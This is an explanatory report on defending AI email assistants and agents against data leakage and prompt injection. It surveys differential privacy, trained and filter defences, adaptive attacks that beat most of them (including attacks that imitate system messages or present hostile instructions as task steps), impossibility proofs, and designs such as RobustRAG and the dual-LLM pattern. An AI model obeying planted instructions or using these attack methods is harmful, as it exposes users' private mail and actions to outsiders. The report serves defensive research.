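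Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If a secret occurs in k records, the limit for all of them together is k × ε. Two copies at ε = 2 give an ε of 4 and a factor of about 55, so an observer's 1% suspicion could rise to as much as 36%. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Seven copies give an ε of 14 and a factor of 1.2 million, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless. The model may still not leak the document, and Google's test suggests that it mostly doesn't, but this is again evidence from a test rather than a formal guarantee.

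A developer who knows which texts belong to which person can protect each person's whole contribution instead. Sinha and McKenna say this would be the better choice for such data. It requires more noise or more people, and the model may still learn a secret that several people wrote about, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data. If five colleagues discuss a sixth colleague's illness by email, removing any one person's messages leaves the illness in the other four people's, so the model may learn it without breaking the guarantee. Some researchers would prefer to protect each secret wherever it occurs, but then someone has to find every occurrence.

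Newer training methods raise the same issue. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a guarantee for models that learn from scores on their answers. The guarantee applies to a single prompt, so a person is less protected with each prompt they contribute. It also covers only the finished weights, so the developer must keep the training logs secret. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the research behind VaultGemma's design, cautions that differential privacy alone may not be enough when developers train on users' data.

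### Text in the context is not covered

None of this protects the mailbox in the Project X example. The emails enter the context after training, so the guarantee does not cover them. VaultGemma could copy a password from its context into a reply without violating the guarantee.

Models are good at copying text from a prompt. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, it did so equally well whether or not the passages came from its training data. Memorisation played no part, because the prompt contained the text.

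Researchers have tried to extend differential privacy to this data, which they call private inference. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) takes one approach, the "local" setting, where the user's side randomises the text before sending it to the model. The guarantee then limits what anyone who receives the altered text, including the company running the model, can infer about the original. However, the model has to work from damaged text, and names and numbers, which most need hiding, are often what the task depends on.

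The other approach adds noise as the model generates text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) does this under a related definition of privacy, scaling the noise to the disagreement within an ensemble. Under differential privacy, every token of output can reveal a little more about the protected text. If each token has an ε of 0.1, the simple sum after 100 tokens is 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Better accounting lowers the total, but it still grows with each reply. A privately trained model avoids this because its weights are fixed and it doesn't use the training data again. Ramesh and colleagues note that maintaining a guarantee over many queries to a private document collection remains hard.

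Differential privacy would suit the email assistant badly even if it were efficient. It makes the output nearly the same whether or not any one record is present, which is fine for counting how many emails mention a delay. But if one email says the project has lost its funding, the manager wants to know, and a summary that protected each email would have to leave that out. The guarantee also puts the same limit on what every reader can learn, while the user wants the manager to learn things that the outsider must not.

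## How far do training and filters reduce prompt injection?

Developers of email assistants mostly try to make the model harder to fool. They train it to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or they mark that text in the prompt or scan it before the model reads it. These measures lower the attack success rate, to well below 1% in some recent tests, but none rules out a successful attack. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

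### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the best-known training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It ranks the developer's instructions highest, the user's next, and text returned by tools lowest. They generated training conversations in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction. They trained the model to follow the instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked request, and to answer as though it weren't there if the two conflicted. For the Project X assistant, an example of a conflict might pair an email that asks for a copy of the mailbox with an ordinary summary as the correct output.

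StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues also published in 2024, changes both the model and the program around it. The program uses reserved markers to separate the instruction from the data in the prompt, and deletes any copy of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that had instructions planted in the data and correct answers that ignored them. A later method, SecAlign, gives each example one answer that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the planted instruction, then trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

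Ordinary code deletes the forged markers, so that step works whatever the attacker writes. But how the model treats correctly marked data depends on what it learned in training. Training adjusts the weights until the model ignores the planted instructions in the examples, in the hope that it will also ignore instructions nobody thought to include. Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on style to identify roles, and an attacker can imitate a style without using any reserved marker.

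### Marking and scanning the text

Some defences don't require training the assistant's model. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, along with instructions for how the model should treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both are easy to add, but they only add text to the same token sequence that contains the attacker's text, and the model may give the attacker's text more weight.

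A classifier is separate from the assistant and is usually a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known injections to tell the two apart. The program runs the classifier on each incoming email and withholds flagged emails from the assistant.

Hostile instructions are hard to filter because they can look like ordinary office mail. A request to forward a document may be legitimate in one email and an attack in another, and the classifier has little information besides the wording. A stricter setting catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate mail. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. The user would get about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and would probably soon stop checking them.

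DataSentinel and MELON are more elaborate detectors that monitor a model's behaviour. DataSentinel gives a model the suspect text and tells it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user's request.

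### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

All of these defences did well in their developers' own tests, but those tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As is usual in computer security, they assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power and may know how the defence works.

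The automated attacks ran in a loop. The attacking program proposed several texts, scored how close each came to the attack's goal, and used the best to propose new ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the earlier texts. In another, the researchers also updated the attacking model's weights after each batch of attempts so that its attempts improved.

Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the automated attacks beat all ten:

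| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on marked-off data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden key | Every case tested |
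| MELON | Second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The other two defences were against jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark its authors had used. StruQ's benchmark, for example, only required the attacker to make the model print a chosen phrase, which is much easier than stealing an email.

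The successful attacks help explain why the defenses failed. Most of those against the trained models imitated a system message, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about style. An attack on sandwiching presented the hostile instruction as a step needed to complete the user's task. Repeating the task did not help, because the model was already treating the hostile instruction as part of it.

The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents in 40 challenges. Contestants typed the hostile text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Together they beat every challenge. On a subset used to compare the two approaches, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. A single contestant would have done worse than the group, but a company with a popular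 assistant also faces many attackers at once.

These attackers had advantages that the outsider in the Project X example may lack. The automated search received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt, and contestants could see why an attempt had failed. An outsider who sends one email sees only the reply, if there is one. However, an attacker can often practise on a personal account with the same product before emailing the target. The search also beat MELON 76% of the time without being given any information about that defence.

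The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to current models. Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues recommend classifiers as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

### An output check that held

One fixed filter has withstood a long adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system message containing three secrets, including a login token. They tested direct injection: an attacking program running on the same model sent messages as the user to try to extract the secrets. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next messages. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

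Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. A screen on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a classifier, failed first, at round 39. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds. A ranking of instructions, stated only in the prompt and not trained into the model, lasted 247, and sandwiching lasted 277. None of these defences had leaked all the secrets in a shorter test of 25 rounds, so a developer who stopped there would have thought much better of them.

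The output check was ordinary code that compared each reply with the system message and blocked any reply containing text copied from that message. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

The number of attacks matters less than it seems to, because the check that blocked leaks and the program that counted them both searched for exact copies of a secret, in much the same way. The check would therefore block any leak that the program could count. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could get past both, as the researchers acknowledge.

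Still, the check provides a real but narrow guarantee. If the code is correct and every reply passes through it, no reply containing an exact copy of a listed secret reaches the user. This follows from what the code does, so establishing it doesn't require testing 15,000 attacks. Persuasion cannot change the result, because the check does not interpret the reply.

This would do little for the Project X assistant. A developer can list login tokens in advance because they are fixed strings, but any sentence in a mailbox might be private, and the manager's summary is supposed to include some of those sentences. The check also covers only replies to the user, so emails sent by the agent would have to be checked too. And if attackers can see that the program blocked a reply, they learn that the reply probably contained something on the list.

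Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler step of keeping credentials out of the prompt. Ordinary code can hold the credentials and use them when the model requests a tool call, so the model has none to reveal.

Combining the weaker defences also helped somewhat. With all of them in place but no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where each secret alone was worth 0.3. The attacker obtained fragments of the system message but no secrets.

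### What current models achieve

Developers now train models against more varied attacks than StruQ or SecAlign used. Nasr and colleagues point out that this mattered in earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training gave some real protection, at least against attacks of the same kind.

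OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, which lowers the success rate 18-fold, to 0.21%.

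Both rates are averages per query, so they measure the risk from one attempt, not from an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI uses a stricter standard in one of its jailbreak tests, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. GPT-Red also supplied the internal injection tests, so Astra had trained against a similar attacker, and an unfamiliar one might do better.

Results also vary within the GPT-6 family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol failed to resist indirect injection 2.87% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as Astra. Both models resisted direct injection 99.99% of the time. Indirect injection is the main concern for an email assistant, so a score for direct injection alone could be badly misleading.

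Anthropic has reported success rates for attackers allowed more attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's documents. Anthropic also said in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark built by an outside security company, Gray Swan. Anthropic has since updated the model, most recently in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these results are for an older version.

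A model's resistance can depend heavily on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reported, from Anthropic's February 2026 documents for Claude Opus 4.6, that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

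### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

The companies that report these improvements do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune and that an attack success rate of 1% was still a meaningful risk. A month later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams in a post about its Atlas browser and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar view from David C, who wrote that there may never be a fix like the one for SQL injection. These statements are older than the best models, but a rate of 0.21% is consistent with them.

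Even Anthropic's 1% is a serious risk because an attacker can try repeatedly, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance would be 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000.

If a defense blocks all 100 attacks in a test, the true attack success rate could still be about 3%, and blocking all 300 in a larger test only lowers that limit to about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.00994. A defense could therefore block all 300 attacks and still give an attacker with 100 attempts a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

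Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next, which isn't true of real attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts about 98% of the time, and almost always within 200. The measured rate was 78.6%, so the simple formula overstates the risk here. The gap suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and that every attempt failed in others.

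An adaptive attacker creates the opposite error. The attacker can learn from each failure, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Once a text works, the attacker can also send it to everyone who uses the same assistant, and it may be far more likely to work again than the average attempt in any earlier test.

The sandwiching defence that Deep and colleagues tested shows how large this error can be. It went through 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, without a serious leak. The formula for independent attempts would have given a serious leak rate of at most about 0.1%. In the next round, the attacker found a message that scored 0.95 out of 1.

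## Can the model itself be proved to resist hostile text?

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model will resist every hostile text, and several recent papers argue that such a proof is impossible. Their theorems are narrower than their titles suggest, because each rules out only a particular kind of defence under particular assumptions. None rules out a secure agent built around a model that attackers can fool. One positive result covers systems that answer a question from many retrieved passages, only a few of which are hostile. Designers of these systems can sometimes prove that the hostile passages cannot corrupt the answer.

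### Rewriting every prompt

One way to protect a model is to put a rewriter in front of it, a program that turns each incoming prompt into a safe one. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that, under certain assumptions about the space of possible prompts, no rewriter can have all three of these properties:

- it is continuous, which means that nearly identical prompts get nearly identical rewrites;
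- it leaves safe prompts exactly as they were;
- it makes every prompt safe.

A one-dimensional example shows the main idea. Suppose every prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its risk equals its position, and it counts as safe if its risk is below 0.5. The rewriter has to leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it moved 0.5 to 0.2, then 0.4999 and 0.5 would end up far apart despite being almost identical, and a continuous rewriter can't do that. So 0.5 has to stay at 0.5, which is not below the threshold, and at least one prompt that doesn't count as safe gets through.

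The general proof works the same way. Let f(x) be the risk of prompt x, τ the threshold and D(x) the rewritten prompt. The rewriter leaves safe prompts, those with f(x) < τ, unchanged. Because D is continuous, it also leaves any limit of safe prompts unchanged. If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some limit z of safe prompts has f(z) = τ. Therefore D(z) = z, so the rewritten prompt is still at the threshold.

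In the one-dimensional example, the failure can be limited to that single point. A rewriter that sends every x above 0.5 to 1 − x is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and brings everything else down to 0.5 or lower. If real harm begins only at 0.6, this rewriter prevents all of it. Bhatt and colleagues similarly advise choosing a threshold at which the model's behaviour is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

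A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. It applies only if the risk rises steeply in some direction near the threshold and the rewriter can only move prompts in directions where the risk changes slowly. It doesn't apply to the one-dimensional example, because that example has only one direction.

To test the stronger theorem, the researchers mapped GPT-3.5's responses on a grid, arranging prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a smooth rewriter that moved prompts across the grid in directions that barely reduced their risk. The theorem predicted that three specific cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. A second simulated rewriter, which was not continuous because it could jump up to eight cells at a time, left no unsafe cells.

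### Prompts are made of separate tokens

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in the language Lean, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. But it is doubtful whether the assumptions describe text, because a prompt is a string of tokens, with nothing halfway between two neighbouring strings. Deleting the word "not" can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

The paper gives a counterexample of this kind, with only two prompts, 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and a rewriter that turns both into 0. The rewriter leaves the safe prompt unchanged, makes every output safe, and is continuous because neither prompt has any close neighbours. The theorem doesn't apply because the space of prompts is in two separate pieces.

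Bhatt and colleagues have two replies. The first is that one can always draw a continuous risk surface through any finite set of measured prompts, and the theorem holds for that surface. This is true, but the prompt that gets through may be a point between real prompts, which nobody can type. Although a model converts tokens into vectors, which can vary continuously, an attacker who sends text can reach only the vectors that correspond to actual tokens.

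The second reply is a theorem for finite sets that doesn't use continuity. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is because when the rewriter turns an attack into a safe prompt s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both end up as s. That is hardly a defect, since the rewriter is meant to remove whatever made the attack different. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and conclude that any software looking for attacks has to examine the text before the rewriter changes it.

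The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that can refuse. In the one-dimensional example, such a filter would pass every prompt below 0.5 and replace the rest with 0, which could stand for a refusal. Its output jumps at 0.5, but developers have no reason to object to that. The paper explicitly exempts blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, human review and safety training.

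Most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated were of this exempt kind, so the trilemma doesn't explain their failure. They failed because they could not recognise the attacks. The trilemma doesn't address that problem, because it concerns what a rewriter could do even if its designer knew the exact risk of every prompt.

### Telling trusted from untrusted text

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) is about recognising the attacker's text. An ordinary model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and uses the same vector whether the token came from the user or from a stranger's email. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens.

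Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of vector. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds give to any one set of vectors. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

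The formula follows from that definition. The observer chooses a set A of vectors to call "untrusted". Let T(A) be the probability that a trusted vector falls in A, and U(A) the probability that an untrusted one does. The observer is wrong about trusted text with probability T(A) and about untrusted text with probability 1 − U(A), which average to ½ × (1 − [U(A) − T(A)]). The best choice of A maximizes U(A) − T(A), and that maximum is TV.

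If the distance is 0.98, the best possible error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. This error is an average over the text each source normally produces. Even a small overlap could matter, because an attacker would look for unusual text whose vectors fall in the overlap, where the observer does much worse.

### Do the distributions have to overlap?

The distributions of token embeddings in system prompts and user messages overlap. The word "the" has the same embedding everywhere, and Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in user messages. But a model can also use a token's context to judge it, and for the deeper layers, which take the surrounding text into account, Pant and colleagues only assume that the distributions overlap.

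The evidence for this assumption is weak. The researchers ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the internal vectors using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It peaked at 0.91 in the eighth layer and fell to 0.76 near the output, which they interpret as substantial overlap. However, this statistic mainly measures how far apart two sets of points are. Two sets that are close together but don't overlap can score close to zero, even though their total variation distance is 1. The system prompts and user messages also differed in subject and style, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the source.

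The role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues are better evidence, because a classifier misclassified text inside tool markers as a user's words. But the experiments tested particular trained models and don't show that every model must lose information about the source of its text. Pant and colleagues argue that an attacker can forge the markers, but a program can delete forgeries, as StruQ's does. The prompt as a whole then contains enough information to identify the source of every token. Whether the model keeps and uses this information depends on its training.

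The last step of the proof is about training. Pant and colleagues want a model's decisions about tool calls, refusals and memory to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how the writer encoded it. For example, a request should have the same effect in plain English as in a scrambled spelling. The number of possible encodings is unlimited, but developers can train on only finitely many, and success on those does not guarantee success on the rest.

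This is correct, but it shows only that training examples alone can't provide the guarantee. It doesn't follow that the model must fail on some encoding, as the paper concludes. By analysing a sorting program's code, a programmer can prove that it works on infinitely many lists, even though tests cover only a few. Doing the same for a model with billions of weights would be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

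The property is also an odd stand-in for resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the property.

### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer can make an untrusted model safe with a separate filter that reads prompts before the model does. They don't address what happens inside the model. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. These puzzles are quick to set but take a known amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working at once.

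If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a way to generate prompts that can make it produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the harmless ones.

The theorem states that such models and prompts exist. This rules out a universal filter that uses much less computation than the model and works for any model without access to its internals. The theorem doesn't imply that any commercial model is one of the models it describes, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. A developer therefore can't conclude from the theorem that a particular filter on a particular product misses anything.

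Ball and colleagues think a contrived example should still worry people. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a reasonable warning, but not evidence about any existing language model.

The condition that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic. Companies usually screen text with small classifiers because running a second large model on every email would be expensive. Ball and colleagues also argue that if a filter were as capable as the model, the developer could use it in the model's place. They have theorems about more powerful prompt filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. A company that trusts its model, as Costa and colleagues do in their threat model, can ignore that case.

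A similar theorem applies to filters on the model's output. A model and a standard of harm can exist for which no efficient filter recognises the harmful answers, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model did. This applies when harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. When harm is easy to recognise, Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build. Deep and colleagues tested an easy check, which searched replies for exact copies of listed secrets. Checking whether an email's recipient is on an approved list is also easy, so external monitors can enforce such rules.

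### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that conventional security models can never make AI completely secure. The mathematics doesn't support the result reported in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them.

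*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules will leave some true statements unproved. Vassilev's unprovable statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the safety policy blocks.

No checker can verify such a statement when n is large, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a checker could. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs x, the prompt that the proof is about. This program consists of the number n and a fixed amount of code. If n is a billion, writing n down takes about 30 bits, so the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits. But the checker has verified that no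 program this short can output x, which is a contradiction.

The unprovable statements concern how short a program could produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail can stop it. Every prompt in the proof is, by definition, one that the policy already blocks. The same statements would be unprovable for a guardrail that refused everything, even though no prompt would get past it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the theorem.

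Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the ones to block exists in principle. Vassilev points out that there are far too many prompts to test, but this is a practical obstacle, not a logical one.

The practical advice is sensible even without the theorem. Help Net Security reports that Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

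### Giving data its own representation

The impossibility results leave several designs open. Bhatt and colleagues exempt changes to the model's architecture, and Ball and colleagues consider only filters that can't see inside the model. Pant and colleagues list the following designs as outside their theorem:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface;
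- fixed limits on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens, so that untrusted text can't influence the parts that control actions;
- a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow;
- a permanent label on each token that shows its source and that an attacker can't alter.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) implements something close to the last of these. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in each embedding two at a time and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "send" therefore has a different vector in an email than in the user's request. The program that assembles the prompt decides which tokens are data, so nothing an outsider writes in the email can undo the rotation.

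The researchers applied this to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks. They compared the results with the same models trained without the rotation but with markers and a prompt to separate instructions from data. On four tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rates were:

| Test | Without rotation | With rotation |
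|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like its training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

The results varied widely between models. On the last test, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, while for Llama 2 7B it rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. In another experiment, the researchers gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, and the model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

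Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens inside one of the models. With the rotation, it was 100% accurate from the first layer. By the formula above, a total variation distance of 1 would give this result, since the best possible error would be zero. Attacks still succeeded. A model can have perfect information about where a sentence came from and still follow an instruction in it, because nothing forces the later layers to use that information correctly.

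Pant and colleagues describe ASIDE as the kind of separation their result calls for. But avoiding their impossibility theorem doesn't prove that a model resists attacks. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, also produced perfectly separable embeddings at the start, but the separation faded in later layers and ISE hardly reduced attacks on average. The tests of both methods covered only single exchanges, not an agent's long series of tool calls.

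A fixed limit on attention could provide a guarantee, because it would hold whatever the model had learned. The Project X assistant must still read emails to summarise them, so the limit could protect the choice of tool and recipient but not the content of the summary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that even a model that could always identify the source of every sentence might lack the facts to determine whether an action was appropriate.

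### Outvoting a hostile passage

The positive result concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program, such as an AI search engine, searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much damage one bad passage can do. In its tests, a small model checking factual claims was fooled 0.4% of the time with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

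*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. In its simplest form, the program runs the model on the same question once for each retrieved passage, showing it only that passage, and then takes a vote among the answers. A hostile passage may completely control the answer from its own run, but it can't affect the other answers.

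Suppose the vote from ten honest passages on a multiple-choice question is 7 for answer A and 3 for answer B. An attacker replaces one passage. In the worst case, the lost passage supported A and the new one supports B, so the vote becomes 6 to 4 and A still wins. If the attacker replaces two, the vote could be 5 to 5, so A is guaranteed to win only if at most one passage is replaced.

In general, A is safe if its lead among the remaining honest votes is larger than the number of hostile passages. With one hostile passage, that lead is at least 6 − 3 = 3, which is more than 1. With two, it may be only 5 − 3 = 2, which is not more than 2. The guarantee holds whatever the hostile passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and the model doesn't resist the hostile text at all.

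In the setting that Xiang and colleagues mainly study, the attacker's passages replace the lowest-ranked honest ones. This can help the defender. If the two lowest-ranked passages both supported B, losing them would leave the count at 7 to 1, and two hostile votes for B would bring it only to 7 to 3.

Most questions aren't multiple choice, so a vote has to count "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore collects keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from these keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers to be kept, and one passage is hostile. A word that appears in three or more of the answers from clean passages is always kept, and a word that appears in fewer than two is always dropped. The attacker can affect only words that appear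 in exactly two. The researchers generate a final answer for every combination of those words and take the quality of the worst one as the guarantee. If there are more than about 15 such words, there are too many combinations to check, so they count the question as having no guarantee.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could certify that the answer would stay correct under attack for 38% of the questions. They mainly tested one hostile passage among ten. Computing the certificate requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate the system on a test set but not to guarantee the answer to a new question.

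Later systems are meant to improve on this. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses each document's apparent reliability, based for example on its rank in the search results. Xiang and colleagues had chosen not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from several random sets of three passages. Its standard test has eight passages, and 20% of them, rounded down, are hostile, which again means just one. A random set of three leaves out that passage 62.5% of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also bases its certificate on agreement among passages.

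All such methods need the useful honest passages to outnumber the hostile ones. This is plausible for a popular question on the web, where many sites give the same answer and an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results. It is much less plausible for a mailbox. Ten emails about Project X will mostly contain different information, and a rule that keeps only what appears in several emails will leave out important news that appears in just one.

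The vote also protects only the final answer. If the model could call tools while reading a single passage, a hostile passage could make it send an email before the program counted the votes.

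## What is gained by planning before any untrusted text is read?

A hostile email can't make an agent send anything if the model that reads the email has no tools and the model that has tools never reads it. Designers who split an agent this way assume that an attacker can take over any model that reads untrusted text, so they use ordinary code to limit the damage instead of depending on the model being hard to fool. Hostile text then can't add an action to the agent's plan, but it can still distort the information used in those actions. Some tasks also can't be planned without reading some of the untrusted text first.

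Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend agents that can do less.

### Two models and a controller

An early design of this kind comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planning model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is conventional software that runs the tools and stores the results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

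1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1. It has not seen the email, only the name.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2, and tells the planning model that the summary is ready.
4. The planning model asks the controller to show the user $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text.

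If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. This arrangement is close to David C's rule that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges.

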